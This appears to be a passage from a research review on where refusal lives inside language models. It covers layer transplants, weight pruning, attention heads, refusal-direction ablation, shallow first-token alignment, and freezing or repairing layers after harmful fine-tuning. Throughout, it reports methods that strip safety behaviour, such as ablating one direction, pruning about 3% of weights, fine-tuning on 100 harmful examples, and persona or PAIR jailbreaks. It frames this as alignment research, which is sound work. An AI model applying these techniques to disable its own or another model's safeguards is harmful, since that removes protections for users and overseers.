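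The margins were tiny, with layers 8–11 beating the next best block by a single prompt in four of the searches. On SGXSTest, five blocks tied at 3 refusals in the Qwen search, and all eight scored zero in the Llama search. Zong and colleagues broke these ties by counting safe answers that weren't explicit refusals. On the 100 new prompts, layers 8–11 led again with 13 refusals, but layers 20–23 had 11. Layers 8–11 may well be a little more useful than the other blocks, but 13 refusals is weak localization when the full MLP transplant produced 61. The two pairs also differed in which half of the layers mattered more. In the Llama pair, nearly all the refusals came from transplanting the first half, whereas in the Qwen pair the second half did at least as well as the first on every benchmark, and better on the 100 new prompts (44 refusals to 24).

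In five of the six searches, adding another of the donor's blocks lowered refusal at some point. For the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. For the Llama pair on SGXSTest, they fell from 8 to 4 when the seventh of eight blocks was added. Some of these drops may be luck, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. A search that keeps the best score on 30 prompts tends to keep lucky scores, which later steps fail to match. In the 100-prompt check, the final drop was only from 64 to 61.

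The opposite kind of result, where most of the behaviour appears only when blocks are combined, is better evidence that blocks interact. In the Llama pair on AdvBench, Zong and colleagues got one refusal in total when they copied the eight blocks one at a time, and 17 when they copied all eight together.

These results are also limited to prompts on which the donor and recipient disagreed, so the counts measure how much of that disagreement a transplant removes, not how often a model refuses ordinary harmful requests. The 100-prompt check used the same filter and covered only the Qwen pair.

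It is also unclear what the transplants in the Llama pair contain. Zong and colleagues describe the donor as a fine-tuned version of the instruct model, but they call the recipient Llama-3.1-8B, which is the raw base model's name. If the recipient was the raw base, the copied weights include general instruction training as well as safety training. A single block might then transfer almost nothing because the hybrid can't follow instructions properly.

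### Layers that work only together

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) gives a simple definition of the interaction between layers. Suppose a vector h reaches layer i, which adds gᵢ(h) to it, and a later layer j then adds its own update. Ignoring the layers in between, the part of layer j's update that depends on layer i is

δᵢⱼ(h) = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h).

If δ is zero, layer j has the same effect whether or not layer i has acted, and the effects of the two layers can add up. If δ is large, much of layer j's effect occurs only when both layers are present. A transplant that copies the tuned version of layer j without the tuned version of layer i can lose that part of the effect.

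Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much this matters for the later layers of tuned models. For each prompt, Zhou found the first point at which the base and tuned models preferred different next tokens. The outcome Y is the lead of the tuned model's token over the base model's, in logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Zhou then combined early and late layers from the two models in all four ways and calculated

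C = [Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)] − [Y(base early, tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)].

C is near zero if the tuned late layers work equally well on top of either model's early layers, and positive if they work better on top of the tuned model's.

In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the late layers were roughly the last 40% of layers. Using the tuned late layers instead of the base ones raised the lead of the tuned model's token over the base model's token by an average of 2.44 logits when the early layers were also tuned, but by only 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model. The difference between these increases, C, averaged 1.68 and was positive in all five pairs. The increases multiply the odds of the tuned model's token over the base model's by about 11 and 2, respectively.

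Fine-tuning doesn't always create this dependence. The late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, work just as well after the base model's early layers as after OpenMath2's own. They raised the lead on mathematics prompts by 3.43 logits in the first case and 3.28 in the second.

To find out what makes the difference, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA updates on the same answers, in four output formats. In each pair, one update trained the model to choose the format from ordinary instructions, and the other from invented codes such as "::DAX::". On Qwen3-4B, C was 5.56 logits higher with the codes than with ordinary instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 4.18 higher, and it was higher in all six pairs of runs. A plausible reason is that the base model's early layers can already interpret "answer in JSON" but need retraining to interpret the code.

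Zhou's experiment measures the choice of a single token, and only 75 of the 600 prompts for the five pairs were harmful requests, so it doesn't establish how far refusal depends on early layers. But it suggests another reading of the Llama transplants by Zong and colleagues, in which the second half of the donor's layers transferred just 2 refusals out of 90. Those layers may have little to do with refusal, or they may affect it only when the donor's earlier layers are also present.

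### Pruning weights

Pruning means setting weights to zero. The best-known attempt to find safety this way is by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, who worked on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat models. They scored each weight w by

|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L measures how unlikely the model finds a given response. This estimates how much L would change if w became zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5, for example, scores 0.1. They calculated one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, then removed weights that scored high on the refusals but not on the ordinary instructions.

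Removing fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights raised its attack success rate from zero to over 90%. To preserve the model's general abilities, Wei and colleagues had to leave the generally useful weights in place. When they removed the top-scoring safety weights without this exclusion, average accuracy on six language-understanding tests fell from 58% to about 35%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

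Wei and colleagues also removed whole directions from each layer's output, choosing those important for refusal and at right angles to those important for ordinary tasks. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusal. In one case the model complied with 71% of harmful requests under normal prompting, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks was still 58%. This is more convincing than their result for individual weights, where they required only that accuracy stay above 50%. Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, so a fall from 58% to 50% would be a considerable loss. They also counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases, so nonsense from a damaged model can count as compliance.

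These experiments are evidence that the removed weights are necessary for refusal in Llama-2-chat. They don't show that adding the same 3% of weights to a base model would make it refuse. Freezing these weights gave little protection against further fine-tuning.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, later tested whether such regions depend on the prompts used to find them. They applied each method to ten sets of harmful prompts and divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. Identical regions would score 1. They then repeated the calculation after excluding components that also mattered for ordinary instructions:

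| Method | Components of the region | Overlap | Overlap without generally useful components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, the gradient score above | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda (weight size times input size) | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

A fourth method is meant to find consecutive "safety layers" in the middle of a model, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce its published results.

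Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict, though, because a weight counts as shared only if all ten searches find it. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would score practically zero, so the searches do overlap more than chance would predict. The overlap also doesn't show whether removing a region found with one set of prompts would stop refusals on another set. If removing any one of many different sets of weights can break refusal, Wei and colleagues could be right that removing a small region is enough, while Li and colleagues are right that there is no single such region. The test does undermine the idea of a fixed 3% of the weights that a developer could identify once and then protect.

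### Pruning harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers once something has bypassed its refusal, rather than for the weights behind refusal itself. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three Llama and Qwen models, and kept the sign of the score to pick only weights whose removal should make those answers less likely. As before, they spared weights that mattered for ordinary tasks.

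Orgad and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. General abilities mostly survived, with the largest loss in instruction-following. The pruned models also refused more harmless requests, so greater caution explains part of the drop in harmful answers. But harmful answers became rarer even when the researchers disabled refusal, and the models often produced incoherent text instead. Removing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced other types, such as hate speech. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random ones of matching size, did not have the same effect.

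The separation between harmful answers and general ability was clearer in aligned models than in their base models. It grew gradually across the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, especially after preference training. This suggests that alignment training does more than teach a model to refuse, although Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the knowledge behind them remains.

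Orgad and colleagues claim only that these weights are necessary. Keeping them and zeroing everything else would leave a model that can't produce language.

### Neurons and attention heads

In most of this work, a neuron is one entry of the widened vector inside an MLP step, together with the weights that compute it and the weights that multiply it. An attention head is one of several units that carry out the attention step in parallel. Both contain many weights, but far fewer than a layer.

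*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) introduced a method that transplants neurons' activations instead of their weights. At each token, a DPO-trained model runs on the text so far, and the activations of chosen neurons replace those of the matching neurons in the supervised or base model, which then picks the next token. Success shows that these activations can make the recipient behave more safely, but not that copying the neurons' weights would do the same, because the activations depend on the whole DPO model.

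Removing neurons has a different problem, because other neurons may compensate. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that process both images and text, describes a way to handle this. A simple classifier first narrows about a million neurons to about a thousand candidates. The researchers then fix each candidate at its average value on safe requests, measure how far the probability of refusal falls on harmful ones, and compare the fall with that for 300 control neurons. They then repeat the search to find backup neurons. Fixing a neuron at its average disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, which can affect behavior unrelated to safety.

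Findings conflict on whether removing a few attention heads undoes a model's safety training. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes one common measure of a head's importance, which is the average fall in the probability of refusal when that head is removed. A greedy search can then assemble a set of heads with the largest combined effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) instead ranks heads by how strongly their output points along the refusal direction, and reports that switching off a few of them bypasses a model's safety training. But in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), removing up to 20 supposed safety heads from each of three models reversed at most one refusal per model.

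The studies ranked heads differently, so they may have removed different ones, and backup heads could also explain the second result. The ranking method matters. Wei and colleagues found that more than half the heads in Llama-2-7B-chat carried enough information to distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads damaged safety less than removing the weights selected by their own method, when both caused the same loss of general ability. Many heads evidently contain information about harm without being responsible for refusal.

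Removing heads can also make a model safer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and reports that switching off 3% of them cut harmful outputs to below 10%. However, *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off more safety heads made vision-language models more vulnerable, and that switching off 64 also badly damaged their general ability.

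These findings are consistent with the weak results of the attention transplants. A few heads may be necessary for refusal in the tuned model even if the base model's heads can perform much the same function once the base model has the tuned MLP weights.

### Behaviours at different depths

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue that the middle layers matter most for supervised fine-tuning in general. They studied Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. If post-training changed every behaviour in the same layers, finding the layers responsible for refusal would reveal little about refusal in particular.

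Zhao and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between the base and supervised models and tested the hybrids on several benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing the first fifth of the layers in OLMo 2 13B lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. They report the same pattern on other benchmarks. The MMLU differences are too small to support much, since a single score has a standard error of about 0.4 points even on the full test of about 14,000 questions. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge from pre-training, so it was never likely to reveal where fine-tuning acts.

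In new fine-tuning runs, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the attention weights moved in each layer. In OLMo 2 13B, the change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Training the layers that changed most did not give the best results. OLMo 2 7B reached 37.5% on GSM8K when LoRA updates were limited to the second of five segments of the network, compared with 28% when they covered all layers. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

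The study repeated this test on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some of them hateful. It divided the layers of OLMo 2 13B into ten segments. Accuracy was 45.0% when the first segment was trained, peaked at 47.7% for the fifth, and fell to 38.2% for the last. All of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. ToxiGen is the closest the study comes to testing safety, but it is weak evidence about alignment because the task is usually to judge whether a statement is hateful, which is different from refusing a request.

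Other training experiments point to different depths. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) compares many fine-tuned models and finds that improvement correlates most strongly with the size of the weight change about 60% of the way through the network. For preference training of Llama-3.1-8B, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports large gains from training the bottom layers and small gains from training the top layers. These results concern which layers are good to train, but a behaviour in a finished model may depend on other layers.

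The clearest evidence that post-training changes different behaviours at different depths comes from *Represented but misread*, in which Jochen Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. One task was to judge whether a German text was by a human or an AI. The other was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Supervised fine-tuning made Apertus 1.5 8B worse at judging authorship and much better at judging negated statements. The scores below are for sensitivity (d′), which is zero at chance and negative if the model tends to rank the items the wrong way round:

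| Apertus layers | Authorship of textbook summaries | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 from the base model | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| First 8 from the base model, rest from the supervised model | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| First 8 from the supervised model, rest from the base model | −0.50 | 1.21 |
| All 32 from the supervised model | −0.04 | 4.15 |

The hybrid with the base model's first eight layers judged authorship at least as well as the base model, and judged negated statements as well as the supervised model. Both results come from the same hybrid, so differences between models or methods can't explain the split between the two tasks. When layers were swapped in smaller steps, the change in authorship judgments built up over layers 3–8 in Apertus and 1–14 in OLMo 2 7B. The improvement on negated statements came mainly from layers 9–16 in both models.

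The separation isn't complete. The supervised model's first eight layers also brought part of the improvement on negation, and made authorship judgments worse than in either parent. On the textbook summaries, 10 of 36 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of their parents. When Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on a factual task where post-training had barely changed performance, only one of 28 fell outside that range. Performance on the factual task was far from chance, however, so small disturbances would have affected it less. The authorship result held only partly on a set of short chat messages. There, the base model's early layers removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but the supervised model's first eight layers weren't enough to produce it.

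Laubrock did not test refusal. Zong and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layers 8–11 are the ninth to twelfth, which lie within the range that improved negation. That overlap could be a coincidence, because the block's lead was narrow and the models and methods differ. So post-training can change different behaviours at different depths, but these experiments don't show that it changes refusal at a depth distinct from other behaviours. A direct test would score the same hybrids on refusal and on other trained behaviours, such as following a requested format, to see whether they appear when the same layers are transplanted.

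## Where refusal appears in a model's activations

Unlike transplants, which change activations by copying weights, activation studies keep the weights fixed and read or alter the vectors that pass between layers while the model answers a prompt. Together with studies of output probabilities, they have produced the best-known claims about where refusal is located: that it depends on a single direction, that a few middle layers carry it, and that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a direction, a layer and a token position are different kinds of location.

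### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of a model's activations at one layer by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, for example to label a prompt harmful or harmless. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher total than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the layer contains information that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model may never use it.

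Ablating a direction means subtracting from each activation the part that lies along that direction. If r is a vector of length 1 and x is an activation, the ablated activation is

x′ = x − (r · x) r.

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the product r · x is 2, so ablation gives x′ = x − 2r = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If a behaviour disappears after ablation, the model needed that component to produce it. Adding a multiple of r to the activations tests whether more of the component is enough to induce the behaviour.

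Activation patching replaces the activations of one run with those of another, usually at a single layer. Lee and colleagues used it to restore refusal in damaged models. If the patch restores refusal, the intact model's activations contain enough for the damaged model's remaining layers to produce it. Because each layer adds to a running vector, a patch at layer 15 includes the contributions of every layer up to 15 and doesn't isolate that layer's own effect.

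### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer, for each token that the chat format inserts between the request and the answer, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts.

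Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B generated a warning that yoga could be dangerous when asked for its health benefits. Lee and colleagues later repeated the ablation to check their own methods, and refusal fell from 92–99% to 2–6%. Ablating a random direction had no effect.

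Arditi and colleagues also show that ablation is mathematically equivalent to a rank-one edit of every matrix that writes to the running vector. This edit blocks the channel through which refusal reaches the output, whichever weights compute it, and those weights could be spread over many layers. The equivalence therefore doesn't imply that post-training itself produces refusal through a rank-one change.

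The edit's effect also varied with the model and the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). On HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B's rates hardly differed, at 74.8% and 79.2%. Llama-2 therefore seems to have some way of avoiding harmful answers that still works without this direction, although Arditi and colleagues found signs that the wording of the system prompt doesn't fully explain the difference.

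Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that there is only one such direction. They used an optimizer, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that control refusal while barely changing the answers to harmless prompts. The resulting directions were more precise. When they were ablated, the drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was about 40% smaller on average than with the subtraction method.

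Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for cones of directions. A two-dimensional cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ of two perpendicular vectors in which neither coefficient is negative and at least one is positive, so it includes 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions suppress refusal when ablated. The number five is approximate because, as the dimension grew, more of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone worked poorly, especially in small models.

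Perpendicular directions can still be parts of the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, because the model's nonlinear steps mix them. They therefore set a stricter condition, that ablating either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting it, though each new one suppressed refusal less effectively than those before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and ablating four raised it above the rate for the original direction.

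This is good evidence that the 2024 direction isn't unique, but weaker evidence that there are several distinct mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated by intervening on the original direction, so the optimizer may have found several ways to produce the same outputs. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since removing one direction can be enough to suppress refusal even if removing others would also work.

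The direction also varies with the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for the safety categories were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, with category-specific features that affect the style of the refusal.

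Suppressing refusal through one direction is also easier than restoring it. When Lee and colleagues added the intact model's refusal direction back into a harmfully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting brought the refusal rate back to only 37%, compared with 92% in the intact model. One setting for their Qwen model reached 98%, but that model then refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the intact Qwen refused none.

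They also patched in only the strongest direction of the difference between intact and damaged activations. How well this single direction captured refusal varied by model. In Llama and Yi-1.5-9B, it recovered at most 39% of the full patch's effect. In OLMo 2 13B, it recovered 89% at one layer and all of it at another.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

A direction found by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts could represent the recognition of harm, the tendency to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Following earlier work, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, separated these by token position, taking a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the template tokens after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and differed most in layers 20 to 28.

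In the late layers, an input can activate one direction without the other, and successful jailbreaks affected the two in different ways. Prompts that give the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal and activated the refusal signal. The PAIR result does not fit easily with a simple single-direction account, because the model complied even though its activations pointed towards refusal.

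How much of this structure comes from alignment? Lee and colleagues trained probes on three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B) and on their tuned versions, giving each pair identical input tokens. At four depths, the probes had these scores for separating harmful from harmless prompts:

| Source of the scores | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies alone | 0.834–0.846 |
| Base models' activations | 0.907–0.944 |
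| Tuned models' activations | 0.946–0.976 |

Tuning added only 0.026 to 0.043 at any depth, so most of the information that a linear probe needs is present after pre-training. Much of it is in the words themselves. On this evidence, post-training mainly has to link that information to a refusal.

The word-frequency baseline matters because many studies take harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. Lee and colleagues found that word frequencies alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca, a popular source of harmless instructions, with an AUROC of 0.992, so they drew both kinds of prompt from the same dataset. Chua and colleagues contrasted AdvBench with a collection of ordinary chats, so part of their harmfulness direction may reflect wording or style.

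Harmful fine-tuning breaks the link between a model's information about which prompts are harmful and its refusals more than it erases that information. Lee and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful prompts in six intact models, then applied them unchanged to those models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Across layers and training runs, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and beat the word-frequency baseline in 67 of 72 cases. But in 49 of those cases, the probes' original thresholds classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. The probes still scored most harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the whole range of scores had shifted past the threshold.

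Adjusting the probe's threshold using only harmless prompts fixed part of this problem. On new prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged equally over both classes rose from 60% to 71% (guessing would give 50%). A monitor could conceivably use such a probe to flag requests, but improving the probe doesn't make the model refuse them.

### The first tokens of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined depth of another kind, the position of a token in the answer. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To find out how much work such openings do, they put one at the start of the base models' answers and let the models continue:

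| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Text that begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it, and base models learn this pattern in pre-training. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

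Qi and colleagues found signs that safety tuning mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave a base model and its tuned version the same harmful answers, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Accordingly, supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer raised the tuned models' attack success rate from near zero to over 50%. Harmful fine-tuning also changed predictions for the early tokens most. In one run, six training steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

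They call this shallow safety alignment and suggest that it arises because training seldom reaches the later positions. Human-written examples don't begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that a reward model could penalize.

As this explanation predicts, changing the training can deepen alignment, so shallow alignment is evidently a common result of training rather than a fixed property of language models. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then changes to a refusal. This increased the difference between tuned and base models at later tokens and improved resistance to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change from preference training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses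 harmful text at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models, was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training.

The activations also carry information about harm well beyond the opening of the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. Harmfulness was much easier to read from the activations at these tokens than at the last generated token, and became easier to read further into the response. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response. For the persona and PAIR jailbreaks, they found strong harmfulness and refusal signals, but these came too late to change the course of the response.

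None of this shows that refusal is located in particular layers. Changing any layer's weights can make an answer more likely to open with "I cannot", so alignment that affects only the first few tokens of an answer could still involve layers throughout the network.

### Safety layers and the recovery depth

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that a small set of consecutive middle layers is crucial for distinguishing malicious from normal requests. The study detected these layers by comparing how vectors for different requests change through the network, then set their boundaries by scaling weights and measuring how often the model refused harmless requests. It also proposed freezing these layers during later fine-tuning as a defence, and reported that this preserved much of the model's safety.

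Probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in base models as in tuned ones, so safety training in the middle layers can't be the main source of the model's ability to distinguish them. Those layers might still help turn that distinction into a refusal.

Lee and colleagues tested the same idea by patching six models damaged by training on up to 100 harmful examples: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They patched one layer at a time, at every token, and defined the recovery depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching restored at least half of the refusals that patching the last layer restored.

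In Llama, after 100 training examples, a patch at layer 12 gave a refusal rate of at most 5%, compared with 77–91% at layer 15 and 90–93% at layer 18. The recovery depth, meaning the first layer where a patch restores at least half of the refusals, was 15 in all three training runs. It was still 15 when Lee and colleagues changed the threshold to a quarter or three quarters.

A control experiment patched in activations from other prompts to test whether any patch could restore refusal just by disrupting the harmful answer. Activations from a harmless prompt gave at most 10% refusal at any layer, while those from a different harmful prompt gave about 50% at layers 18 and 23 and over 90% at layer 27. By the late layers, the activations seem to carry a refusal signal that works even when it comes from another harmful request.

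However, a model's recovery depth varies with the number of harmful examples. In all six models, it was greater after 100 examples than after the smallest number that broke refusal. Because the models come from only four families, Lee and colleagues put the probability of all six agreeing by chance at one in sixteen.

### Freezing up to the recovery depth

If damage below the recovery depth is what stops refusal, freezing those layers ought to prevent it. Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the layers frozen and all three training runs per model gave the same disappointing answer:

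| Model (number of layers) | Recovery depth, nothing frozen | Layers frozen | Refusal rate after 100 examples | Recovery depth with the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 15 | 0–17 | 0–1% | 27–28 |
| Tülu 3 8B (32) | 15 | 0–15 | 0–3% | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B (32) | 15–18 | 0–16 | 0–2% | 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B (40) | 19 | 0–20 | 0–1% | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 31 | 0–31 | 0% | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B (48) | 36–40 | 0–39 | 0–1% | 43 |

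The intact models had refused at least 91% of the same kind of request. The failure doesn't depend on LoRA, because training all of Llama's weights gave the same result.

The freeze did reduce harm by another measure. Llama-Guard rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models. The share rated unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63% in OLMo 2 13B, but only from 94–98% to 89–92% in Llama. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network barely reduced that share.

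Some of the movement in the table is inevitable, because the intact and damaged models have identical weights below the frozen boundary. Patching there changes nothing, so any recovery has to happen higher up. How much higher varied by model, from two layers above the boundary in Tülu and OLMo 2 7B to ten or more in Llama. OLMo 2 7B and Yi are weaker tests because their frozen layers didn't cover the recovery depth of every unrestricted run.

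Lee and colleagues varied how many of Llama's lower layers were frozen. The recovery depth stayed at 15 with layers 0–5 frozen, was 15 or 18 with layers 0–11 frozen, and was 29 or 30 with layers 0–23 frozen. They also copied activations in the opposite direction, from the model damaged with layers 0–17 frozen into the intact one. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced refusal to zero, while activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left it at 70–85%, so the upper layers did contain the new damage.

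With fewer harmful examples, the freeze often worked:

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal rate, nothing frozen | Refusal rate, frozen to the recovery depth | Refusal rate, same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
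| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The position of the frozen layers clearly mattered in Llama and OLMo 2 7B. In Yi, freezing layers at either end protected refusal, so the protection can't be attributed to the recovery depth. No comparison was possible for OLMo 2 13B because it kept refusing after 5 or 10 examples even with no layers frozen.

A company that fine-tunes models for customers would more often receive data with a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones. When 5 of 100 training examples for Llama were harmful, the freeze kept the refusal rate at 74–92%, and the model still learned the ordinary task. With 15 harmful examples, the refusal rate fell to 8–14%.

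### Restoring and protecting

Patching intact lower-layer activations into the fine-tuned Llama at layer 15 showed that its upper layers could still refuse, even though fine-tuning had changed them too. This test covered only the changes made by the unrestricted run, but a defence has to withstand every change that training could make to the unfrozen weights. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the upper layers in ways that did stop refusal. Over the boundaries tested, the total size of the update fell to 55% of the unrestricted one, but the average change to each trainable matrix was 57% larger.

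So a developer may not be able to protect refusal in the same place where a researcher can restore it. Lee and colleagues point out that research on factual knowledge similarly found that the layer where patching locates a fact isn't the best one to edit.

The published safety layers had the same weakness. Lee and colleagues froze them in the four models for which *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* gives layer ranges, such as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal rates from at least 93% to at most 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. The original study tested the method on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, which trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears, so its positive results may hold for those cases.

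Freezing more layers doesn't reliably solve the problem. When only the bottom four layers were trainable, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models. When only the last layer was trainable, it fell to 13% or less in four models but stayed at 66–73% in OLMo 2 7B and 90–96% in OLMo 2 13B, which gave no answers rated unsafe. Qwen2.5-14B had a refusal rate of 7–10% and an unsafe rate of at most 3%, another case in which a model lost most of its explicit refusals but rarely gave harmful answers.

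These experiments used one collection of harmful examples and one training objective, and only Llama was tested with the full series of boundaries, so they provide limited evidence about how deep the damage typically goes. These limits matter less for judging freezing as a defence against deliberate attack, because a single successful attack is enough to defeat it.

### Removing the strongest directions of the update

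A developer who has both checkpoints could try to undo the damage instead of preventing it. The weight difference here is the fine-tuned model minus the intact aligned model, so it includes the effects of the harmful training and of whatever else the fine-tuning taught. Lee and colleagues removed only the two strongest singular directions from each matrix of this difference, which selectively reverts the model towards the intact one.

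After short fine-tuning of the attention weights alone, this restored refusal to 76–100% in four models, for every number of examples that had broken it. Removing two random directions never gave more than 26%, although random directions also contain less of the update's energy, so the comparison partly reflects how much was removed. The repair carried over to other harmful prompts, and it didn't increase over-refusal:

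| Model | Refusal rate, AdvBench | Refusal rate, HarmBench | Refusal rate, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95.5% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| After the repair | 94.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

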